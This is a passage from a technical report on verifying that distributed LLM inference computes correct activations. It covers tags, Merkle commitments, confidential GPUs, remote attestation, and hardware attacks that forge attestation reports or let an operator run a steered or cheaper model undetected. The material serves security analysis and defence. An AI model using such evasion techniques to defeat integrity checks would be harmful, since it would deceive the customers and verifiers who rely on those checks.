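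Encryption time depends heavily on the implementation. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) found that AES took about 3 seconds per gigabyte of key-value cache, nearly as long as the prefill that produced it. That was a deliberately unoptimised, worst-case test, about 30 times slower than the encrypted path that Asad and Grunseid measured. A 130-megabyte cache takes 0.4 seconds at the slower rate and 13 milliseconds at the faster one.

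Some fast designs also protect less than they seem to. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) built AES into a network switch, which keeps the encryption work off the servers. Their prototype reached 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted RDMA on the same equipment. It encrypts each 16-byte block separately and adds no authentication tag, because they aimed only to prevent eavesdropping. An attacker without the key could therefore swap two blocks, each holding eight 16-bit activations.

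### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

Tags protect a tensor on its way to the next worker, but a verifier who wants to inspect it later needs assurance that the worker has not replaced it. The worker can commit to a tensor $h$ by publishing the hash $H(r \,\|\, h)$, where $r$ is a random string. It later reveals both $r$ and $h$. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find a second tensor with the same hash.

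The random string keeps the commitment from leaking information. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed records of language model requests, notes that an observer can guess a short request, hash the guess and look for a match. The same attack works on activations, because someone with the same open model and hardware can compute the activations for a guessed prompt.

If the worker commits after the verifier names the positions to inspect, a dishonest worker can serve the answer from a model that costs less to run and use the right one only for the inspection. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) therefore has the provider publish its commitment before the verifier draws random positions. The commitment also includes hashes of the input and output, which tie it to the answer the user received.

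One hash over a whole request would force the worker to send everything in order to prove anything. A Merkle tree solves this. Take a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 two-byte entries, and a text of 1,000 tokens. The layer outputs come to

$$1{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ GB}.$$

The worker hashes each of the 80,000 vectors together with its context and a fresh random string. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The worker then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one 32-byte hash remains. It publishes this hash, called the root. This takes 17 rounds because 80,000 is between $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ and $2^{17} = 131{,}072$.

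Suppose the verifier asks for layer 40 at token 500. The worker sends that vector, its context and random string, and an opening path, which consists of the 17 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root ($17 \times 32 = 544$ bytes). The verifier hashes the vector, joins the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. It then compares the final hash with the published root. The vector is 16 kilobytes, so the path adds only about 3%.

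The worker can build a 7-level tree over each token's 80 layers and publish its root immediately, without waiting for the end of the answer. It can then join the 1,000 token roots in a 10-level tree. The path still has 17 hashes.

A verifier needs more data to recompute a layer than to open one vector. Attention at token 1,000 reads from all earlier positions, so recomputing layer 40 there requires the output of layer 39 at all 1,000 positions. Those vectors take up 16 megabytes, and their paths add at most half a megabyte.

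Storage is a larger burden than hashing because the worker has to keep 1.3 gigabytes per request until the verifier can no longer ask for it. If the worker can reproduce its computation bit for bit, it can instead keep the input and the batch records and recompute any vector on demand. Otherwise the recomputed hashes may not match. Committing to less data also reduces storage. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit to the model's scores at each choice of token or expert, which takes about 1 kilobyte per token, compared with 1.3 megabytes in the example.

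*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashes with commitments to polynomials that pass through the activation values, which lets a worker open single entries with short proofs. Committing to the residual stream after every layer of LLaMA2-13B and preparing the proofs added 98.6 milliseconds to an inference of about 10 seconds. The paper reports proofs 63 times smaller than those of a Merkle tree, but its Merkle tree has 64 branches at each node, so a proof must include 63 neighbouring hashes for every level. In the largest test, with 16.8 million leaves, a Merkle proof therefore needs 252 hashes, compared with 24 for an ordinary binary tree.

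### Valid tags on wrong activations

Authentication shows who sent a tensor and that it arrived unchanged, and a commitment shows that nobody changed it afterwards, but neither shows that the worker computed it correctly. A worker can add a steering vector at layer 10, tag and sign the result, and build a valid Merkle tree over it, and every check described so far will pass. Baser and colleagues include such a worker in their threat model, and their verifier has to recompute sampled entries from the weights to catch it.

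These tools therefore stop only the network attacker among the five kinds. An intruder or an operator can use the worker's own keys. A supplier's malicious code, a co-tenant who flips a bit in memory, and a faulty processor all change the activation before the worker computes the tag.

Signed commitments make a worker accountable for an error that someone finds later. If a worker has signed both the input it received and the output it sent, anyone who can recompute its share of the layers can show that the output is wrong for that input. Protocols for settling disputes build on this. However, a signature only identifies a key, so if an intruder used the key, an honest operator will be blamed.

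## Hardware isolation with trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, the operator can read and write everything, including the signing key, so a signature on an activation proves little. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that shields code and data from the operator and from other software on the machine. If a worker generates its keys inside a TEE, the operator can neither change an activation in memory nor sign a changed one. The verifier doesn't have to recompute anything, so rounding differences don't matter, but it has to trust the companies that made the chips.

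### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers run customers' software in virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among them and can normally read and write all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP block this access by turning a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, into a TEE called a confidential virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes how each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. The processor's memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts data coming back, so a hypervisor that reads this memory gets only ciphertext.

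Intel also has an older design, SGX, which protects a single program. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that TDX is much easier to use, especially for complicated software, but its users have to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine.

Encryption alone does not stop the host from writing to memory. These processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and each block holds eight 16-bit activations. If an attacker flips one bit of an encrypted block, the processor decrypts the whole block to eight essentially random numbers. In the BF16 format, about a quarter of all bit patterns stand for numbers of at least $2^{64}$ in size, or for infinity or an invalid value. The chance that at least one of the eight is that extreme is

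$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.9,$$

which would usually ruin the answer. So encryption lets an attacker break the model but prevents the attacker from adding a chosen steering vector.

Replay is more useful to an attacker. An attacker can save an encrypted block and later write it back to the same address, and the processor then reads a plausible but old activation. Because inference software reuses buffers, that activation may come from an earlier token or another customer's request.

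Memory integrity means that a virtual machine reads back what it last wrote, or gets an error. AMD's original SEV only encrypted memory. SEV-SNP adds a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that the hypervisor does not own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV for this reason. TDX also tracks ownership, and can store a short authentication code with every 64 bytes.

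Access control should also stop software from replaying old memory blocks, because the hypervisor can't write them back. But the implementation can fail. CacheWarp, one of a dozen studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX that Gu and colleagues cite, found a way for a malicious hypervisor to discard a virtual machine's recent writes, so the machine read old values. Someone with physical access to the memory modules is harder to stop. An authentication code without a counter doesn't reveal replay, because an old block still matches its old code. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware detects replay, but they measured only performance and assumed the security guarantees held.

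### An activation's path through a confidential GPU

During inference most activations exist only in the GPU, so a confidential virtual machine protects few of them by itself. A host administrator can read and change an ordinary GPU's memory directly through the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the main processor. Nvidia blocked this access with a confidential mode introduced in its Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and kept in Blackwell.

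Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted traffic. They used a single H100 in an AMD server. Suppose such a server is one worker in a pipeline and has just received an activation tensor over an encrypted network connection that ends inside its confidential virtual machine.

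1. The GPU driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU have already agreed on a secret at start-up. They derive 44 keys from it on an H100, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and mostly for each direction of travel.
2. The GPU may not read the virtual machine's private memory. The software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM and puts it in a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can read as well.
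3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted tensor, checks its tag and decrypts it into a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Sender and receiver each keep their own message counter, so a replayed tensor fails the check.
4. The virtual machine tells the GPU which kernels to run. They work on the tensor and the weights in plaintext. Once a compute engine has touched the protected region, the hardware blocks it from any memory outside.
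5. The result goes to another GPU over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, or back to the virtual machine through a bounce buffer.

Inside the GPU, only access control protects the activation. Gu and colleagues tested part of this control by reading the entire 16-megabyte window through which the host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. The reads returned a value 7.94% of the time in normal mode and 0.02% of the time in confidential mode. Nvidia has not explained the purpose of the 1,042 fields that remain readable in confidential mode.

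They also found weaknesses in the traffic that manages the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves the queue's read and write positions in plaintext, where the host can change them. This might let the host reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team calls this a partial loss of integrity but did not show that anyone could use it to change an activation.

The evidence is weakest for the path that matters most here, which carries tensors and kernel launches. Nvidia's software for it is closed, and Gu and colleagues rated the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown, though they did see the software fetch the right keys. Asad and Grunseid later copied 8.25 gibibytes out of a Blackwell GPU and found that calls to the decryption routine covered 8.44 gibibytes. This is good evidence that the GPU encrypts bulk copies, but it doesn't show whether a host could interfere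 with kernel launches.

### What each generation encrypts

| GPU | Link to the CPU | GPU memory | NVLink | GPUs per virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext | 1, or all 8 in a server |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Probably plaintext behind a firewall | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | None | 1 |

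*Protection in confidential mode.*

Sources disagree about whether memory on the large Blackwell chips is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it is, though its authors could not rent such a machine to test. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) write that a firewall protects the memory without encryption, but they rely on Gu and colleagues' analysis of Hopper. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers confidential inference, also describes this memory as unencrypted. Nvidia's release notes (2025) mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200, which fits the firewall account.

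The difference between these cards is consistent with where their memory sits. The large chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. Nvidia excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from what its confidential mode defends against. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on the circuit board, where the wires are easier to reach.

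NVLink matters most when an operator splits every layer across several GPUs, because partial results then cross it throughout the computation. Hopper sends them in plaintext. Its multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, which keeps out other customers but not someone who taps the links. Blackwell encrypts the links, so different customers can share the switches. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server. Each had two GPUs and could detect only those two. The host still programmed the switches, and the customers could not verify how. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

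A standard called TDISP lets a GPU join the TEE and access its private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without a bounce buffer. Nvidia calls Blackwell the first GPU capable of this, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must also support it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link only in February 2026.

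### What isolation costs

Published throughput losses range from nothing to more than half, depending on the software and the workload. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) has early figures for the H100, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* has recent ones for the B300. Most of the published measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing.

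| Study | GPUs | Model | Requests at once | Input / output tokens | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | Chats of up to 1,500 | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 1 | Chats of up to 1,500 | None measurable |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama 2 7B | Varied | Varied | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3 8B, standard SGLang | 64 | – | 38.9% |
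| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, modified SGLang | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6 27B, standard vLLM | 128 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% |
| Nvidia | B300 | Qwen3.5 397B | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |

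Yin and Wang found that confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, with large matrix multiplications on a B300 running at 99.8% of normal speed. Almost all the delay arises when the CPU and GPU communicate. This happens at every generated token, when the CPU launches kernels and sends small inputs and the GPU returns the chosen tokens.

Asad and Grunseid measured a cost of about 12 microseconds extra per kernel launch on a B200. In a test with Qwen3.5 9B and eight requests at once, each generation step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds correspond to about 185 launches, roughly what vLLM issues per step. If a step normally takes time $t$ and confidential mode adds a fixed delay $c$, the share of throughput lost is

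$$\frac{c}{t+c}.$$

For this test, the formula gives a loss of $2.28/6.79 \approx 34\%$. The same delay added to a 50-millisecond step would cause a loss of about 4%. Larger models, bigger batches and longer texts tend to lose less because they make steps longer. The formula also explains why the percentage loss can be larger on faster hardware. Yin and Wang report that a workload that lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300, though the two machines ran different versions of vLLM.

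In the early benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model slowed by about half a millisecond per token. A similar delay would have been negligible for their 70-billion-parameter model, which needed 400 milliseconds per token. A well-tuned server generates tokens far faster than that, so the finding that large models run with almost no slowdown partly reflects a slow set-up. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), a newer H100 study, found losses of 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

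The two Blackwell studies attribute the slowdown to different kinds of communication. In their test with 128 requests, Yin and Wang traced 1.54 of the 1.56 lost seconds to 1,138 small copies from CPU to GPU, rather than to launches. Each copy took 44 times as long as usual. In confidential mode, copies that programmers expect to run in the background make the CPU wait. Both explanations may be right for their own workloads, since one test used small batches and the other large ones.

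Software changes recover much of the lost speed. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode raised the time per output token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds with vLLM's default settings. When they turned off the option that tries to overlap these copies with other work, confidential mode was still 9% slower than normal mode with the option on, but within about 1% of normal mode with it off. Asad and Grunseid moved the slow copies to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection. Operators who install an unmodified inference program may not get these improvements.

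Encrypted NVLink adds a different kind of overhead, which grows with the traffic. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption lowered the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18% and raised the delay of a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The 14.4% loss for MiniMax-M2.7 comes mainly from prefill, when the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once. The loss shrinks with longer answers because generation takes up more of the total time. Splitting each layer across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5%, at 94% of the speed. Large models can therefore be protected with little slowdown only if the GPUs do not exchange too much data. Asad and Grunseid expect almost no overhead from passing activations down a pipeline of GPUs, but none of their tests used one.

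Workloads that move large amounts of data between CPU and GPU slow down more. For example, some services keep old key-value caches in CPU memory and reload them when a user returns. In one test of this by Yin and Wang on a B300, the wait for the first token grew from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but the scheduling change brought it back to 413. *PipeLLM* (2024) addresses the same bottleneck on older hardware by predicting which data the GPU will need and encrypting it in advance.

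When a model runs entirely on a CPU, memory encryption does affect the computation, because the processor has to decrypt the weights as it reads them. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured Llama 2 7B on an Intel server processor with prompts of 1,024 tokens. Compared with an unprotected machine, the throughput and latency overheads were 5–6% for SGX and 6–11% for TDX. On two processors, the TDX overhead rose to 12–24%, partly because the link between them is also encrypted. For small models and small batches, the CPU could still be cheaper per token than a confidential H100.

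### Which attackers it stops

Isolation is the first defence so far that stops an operator who attacks through software. If the hardware has no exploitable flaw, neither the operator nor an intruder who fully controls the hypervisor can write a chosen activation into protected memory. Isolation also strengthens the defences against a network attacker, because the keys for the connection stay inside the TEE. The co-tenant has few opportunities left, since Nvidia's confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. If the co-tenant flips a bit in the CPU's encrypted memory, the affected block decrypts to noise.

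But a TEE protects whatever software runs inside it, including malicious software. An intruder who enters the virtual machine through a flaw in the inference program, such as one of vLLM's message-handling flaws, is inside the TEE and can manipulate the model at will. Gu and colleagues point out that whoever controls the virtual machine also controls its GPU. A poisoned library from a supplier also runs inside the TEE, where the hardware prevents the host from inspecting it.

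An operator can also start a confidential virtual machine that already contains a steered or cheaper model. Isolation does not prove which software the TEE loaded, so the verifier needs separate proof of that. Isolation also does not fully protect against physical attacks on the operator's own hardware. A TEE does not repeat or check the arithmetic, so it does not catch errors from a faulty processor, and it cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

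### When only some stages run inside TEEs

Suppose that worker 3 of a pipeline runs in a TEE and worker 2 does not. Worker 2 adds a steering vector to its output, and worker 3 computes

$$h_3 = M_3(h_2 + \alpha v).$$

The TEE guarantees that worker 3 applied the right layers to the vector it received but, like a tag or signature, it doesn't guarantee that the vector itself was correct. Moving the TEE to another worker doesn't help, because the attacker needs only one unprotected stage.

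The same gap can exist within a single server. If the virtual machine is confidential but the GPU is not, the host can change activations in any layer the GPU computes. Older data-centre GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode, and volunteers' home computers rarely contain a GPU with one. A TEE on the CPU can still check the matrix products such a GPU returns, which takes much less work than computing them.

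If every stage runs in a TEE, the workers also have to protect the connections between servers. Nvidia lists GPUDirect RDMA, which normally moves data straight between a GPU and the network, as incompatible with confidential mode, so each activation has to go from the GPU to the virtual machine, across the network to the next virtual machine, and into the next GPU. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, encrypting and decrypting the 8 megabytes from a 1,000-token prompt along this route would add roughly 3 milliseconds per handover, which is tolerable for a pipeline. Splitting each layer across servers would require this transfer about twice per layer, so operators have good reason to keep those exchanges inside one machine or, with the newest hardware, one rack.

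## Remote attestation and its limits

Remote attestation gives the verifier evidence of which software a TEE has loaded, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's claims. The hardware signs a report of the TEE's code and configuration, and the verifier compares the report with the values it expects.

### From start-up to a trusted connection

The attestation steps for a worker in a confidential virtual machine are much the same on Intel and AMD hardware, though the two companies use different names for the parts.

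1. When the host starts the virtual machine, trusted firmware hashes the machine's initial memory. This hash is the launch measurement. The software inside can continue the process, known as measured boot, by hashing each component before running it and adding the hash to a register: $r \leftarrow H(r \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$. Software can extend the register but not reset it, so a program that starts late can't erase the record of what ran earlier.
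2. The serving program creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The verifier sends a nonce $n$, a fresh random number. The program asks the hardware for a report and supplies $d = H(n \,\|\, pk)$, where $pk$ is its public key, for a field that it may fill as it likes.
4. The hardware signs the measurements, the firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is on, and $d$. It uses an attestation key that ordinary software cannot read.
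5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chipmaker's root certificate. It also needs current revocation lists and firmware data, which Intel offers through an online service.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the approved ones and recomputes $d$ from its own nonce and the public key.
7. The verifier opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can complete.

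The nonce prevents the operator from presenting an old report, and the public key in $d$ prevents the operator from fetching a report from an honest machine and attaching a different key. With both in place, a signature on an activation shows which program sent the tensor, which a signature from an ordinary server does not. Timings in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that verifying a TDX report takes only about 14 milliseconds, and the verifier does this once per connection, not once per token.

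Step 7 is difficult to implement securely. Most services use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and combine it with attestation in custom ways. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data to another machine. In a pipeline, that machine could alter every activation it received.

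Sakurai is more optimistic. If the report covers the server's certificate as well as a nonce, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the TEE, and Sakurai argues that only a physical attack can get one. But Sakurai sets aside software bugs that leak keys, and inference software has had many bugs.

### A report for every chip

The GPU signs its own report with a key that Nvidia certifies. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting large generative models on Intel TDX and an H100, relies on the GPU to measure its boot code and firmware and to attest whether confidential mode is on. The virtual machine sends the kernels and weights later, so evidence about them has to come from the CPU side.

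The verifier also has to know that the two reports belong together. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the other GPU is real and can sign a fresh report on request. One remedy is for the serving program to check the GPU over the encrypted link that it set up at start-up, and to include a hash $g$ of the GPU's report in its own:

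$$d = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, g)$$

The GPU evidence is only as trustworthy as the CPU evidence. Chuang and colleagues could already forge CPU reports, so they could have used any program to attest to the GPU.

Each worker in a pipeline adds reports to check, so ten workers with eight GPUs each produce 10 CPU reports and 80 GPU reports. The verifier can collect them all, or each worker can check the next one before connecting to it. With the second method, the client checks only worker 1, whose approved code contains the measurements it will accept from worker 2, and so on. If one worker skips the check, all the workers after it are unverified.

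The reports should also cover each worker's layer assignment. Workers often run the same software image and receive their assignments at startup, so their measurements can be identical. An operator could then leave out a block of layers, or run one twice, without changing any measurement. A worker that restarts, or a spare that replaces it, needs a new report.

### What a valid report proves

If every check passes, the verifier knows that, after it chose its nonce, a chipmaker-certified key signed a description of a TEE with these measurements, this firmware version and these settings. It also knows that software inside the TEE supplied this public key. If the hardware is sound, it loaded the code that these measurements identify.

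*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to that technology, notes that an attestation report does not show that the code is correct. According to the same guide, a verifier has to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, distributes authentic certificates and wrote security firmware without exploitable flaws.

The measurement also covers only what the TEE has loaded and hashed, so it stays the same if an intruder later exploits a bug in the inference program. The report covers a weight file, configuration file or plug-in only if another component hashed it before use. A valid report can therefore establish that the right model was in place, provided that the measurements include the weights. How far it supports the stronger claim that every activation was correct depends on how reliably the loaded code computes activations.

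### When the approved code alters activations

Suppose a serving program for Llama 3.1 8B has an extra line that adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream after layer 20, with the vector $v$ stored among the program's data files. The provider publishes the measurement of this image, and customers' software accepts it. The signature is genuine, the measurement matches, the session key belongs to the TEE and the GPU is in confidential mode, but every answer comes from a steered model.

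Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the parties agreed to. If they agreed to whatever code produces the approved hash, the steered activations are correct, because the reference computation includes the extra line. But customers accepted the 48-byte hash because somebody told them it represented an ordinary Llama server, and no chip can check whether it does.

The provider may not know about the line either, since a supplier could have put it there. In a subtler version, the approved program has a legitimate steering feature that reads its vector from an unmeasured file after start-up. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

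The best available defense against code that tampers with activations is to make its discovery likely. Published source code lets outsiders look for tampering, but the measurement is a hash of the compiled image, which the provider could have built from different source. Reproducible builds fix this by having the provider specify the compiler and every input so tightly that anyone who builds the published source gets the same bits, and therefore the same measurement. This is difficult for inference servers because parts of Nvidia's software are available only in compiled form. Auditors also have to compare the weights with the published model, since a constant steering vector can be hidden in the weight file as a bias.

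A transparency log stops the provider from showing auditors one image and running another. The log is a public, append-only list of measurements, and clients refuse any server whose measurement isn't on it. If the log is a Merkle tree with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a measurement is in the log, and a similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. A dishonest log keeper could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the root hashes they receive.

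Logging leaves a permanent public record of an image, even one made for a single customer or a single afternoon. This removes much of the advantage that runtime tampering has over editing a file, as long as the TEE measures the altered code or vector. Logging does not check what the code does, so an image that steers the model can enter the log as easily as a clean one.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, combines most of these measures. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple publishes the software image of every production release, gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac, releases the source code of some security-critical parts, and pays rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging an image and publishing it, so a steered release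 could run for months before outsiders could start looking, and they would then be searching mostly compiled code. Because Apple also makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, attestation protects more against a rogue employee or an intruder than against a decision by Apple itself. The log and the published images are the main safeguard against such a decision.

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential virtual machines, uses a log of server measurements kept by an outside company. Meta would therefore need that company's help to show different logs to different users. But SC Media lists the service among those affected by the relay flaw, so a client could find the server's measurement in the log and still send its messages to a machine running different software.

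### Breaking the hardware's evidence

Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret and recording measurements accurately. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers broke one or both of these properties on all the main server TEEs from Intel and AMD. Four of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Battering RAM is an active attack that uses a small circuit board against DDR4, an older type of memory. According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, the board costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The board behaves normally at first and later redirects memory accesses, which lets the attacker corrupt protected data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025).

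WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus, but this can undermine integrity on Intel processors because the secrets behind attestation pass through main memory. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which an eavesdropper can recognise. The WireTap team told SecurityWeek that they extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status. Chuang and colleagues did the same for TDX on current DDR5 memory, using second-hand equipment worth less than $1,000. They could then sign any report they liked. In one demonstration, they ran a language model interface without TEE protection, and it passed Nvidia's attestation.

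*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents the first active attack on DDR5 servers. A board built from $159 of parts drops selected memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The processor doesn't detect this because the servers' TEEs do not check whether encrypted memory is current. Asad and Grunseid had assumed that the hardware detects such replay.

De Meulemeester and colleagues gave a rogue virtual machine on TDX the launch measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report for it, so a dishonest operator could pass off a steered model as the approved one without stealing any key. They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory without changing its attestation status. The debug interface can also write to memory, so an attacker could presumably alter activations this way. TDX's optional,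 stronger integrity mode blocks the attack on other customers' machines but not the forged measurement.

Two further attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and modify the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports.

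| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Affected TEEs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Motherboard access, under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Can expose the SGX key, according to Sakurai |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Motherboard access, about $1,000 | SGX (DDR4) | Key stolen |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Motherboard access, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Intel key stolen; on AMD, only an application's key |
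| Shen and Qin | May 2026 | Control of software and firmware | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Root secret stolen |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Reports forged |
| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit, $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP (DDR5) | TDX reports forged without a stolen key |

*Attacks on server TEEs. The physical attacks also require control of the server's software.*

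The chipmakers say they never promised to stop the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that interposers are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers a microcode fix for existing processors impossible. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, though that word hardly describes attacks that use hobbyist equipment costing less than $1,000.

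The vendors' position is consistent, and their documents stated these limits in advance. But many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation report, regardless of its location, so the potential attacker already has physical access to the server.

AMD's answer to Shen and Qin is less convincing. The company saw no need to act because their attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But the operator chooses which firmware to install, so a dishonest one can go back to a version with the flaw.

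### Why a stolen key is worse than a breached machine

An attacker who has breached one TEE can alter the activations that pass through that machine for as long as the breach lasts. An attacker who has the TEE's attestation key can run a steered model on any number of ordinary servers and present validly signed reports for the approved model. Unless the verifier requires different chips, the attacker can use one key to attest for every worker in a pipeline. The attacker can also copy or sell the key. The theft casts doubt on the chip's earlier reports too, because nobody can tell which ones came from the thief without knowing when the key was stolen.

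Chipmakers planned for some key theft. In AMD's design, each firmware version $v$ has its own secret $s_v$, and the processor derives the secrets by repeated hashing from a root secret $s_{255}$:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Someone who breaks version 10 learns $s_{10}$ and can compute $s_9$ and all earlier secrets, but not $s_{11}$. AMD can therefore repair a flaw by releasing version 11, and verifiers can refuse anything older. Shen and Qin obtained $s_{255}$, from which all the others can be computed. The root secret is part of the chip, so no update can replace it.

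The remaining option is revocation, in which the chipmaker adds the chip's certificate to a public list and verifiers who consult the list reject its reports. This works well once somebody knows about the theft, but a machine whose key has leaked can show no sign of it, and a dishonest operator has no reason to report it. Sakurai adds that the chipmaker may take some time to act even after someone reports the theft. A verifier could also refuse every EPYC Milan chip, but that would exclude honest owners too.

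Proof of a chip's ownership or location can help before anyone has noticed a stolen key. A forged report carries the identity of the chip whose key signed it, because the chipmaker's certificate links the key to that chip. If a cloud provider signs a list of the chips in its buildings, the verifier can reject a report signed with any other chip's key, even if the signature is valid.

Several versions of this idea exist:

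- AMD issues registered cloud providers a signing key of their own, called VLEK. It works only with SEV-SNP, and Shen and Qin note that AMD delivers it under the protection of the chip's own key, so it is no safer than that key.
- Intel, despite calling physical attacks out of scope, has released Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define them as signed statements that a particular platform belongs to a named owner.
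- Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about 5 milliseconds to each verification.
- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties the report to a separate security module in the data centre, or to a software version of one. According to Sakurai, that takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may witness a machine in person, and they vote on each addition.

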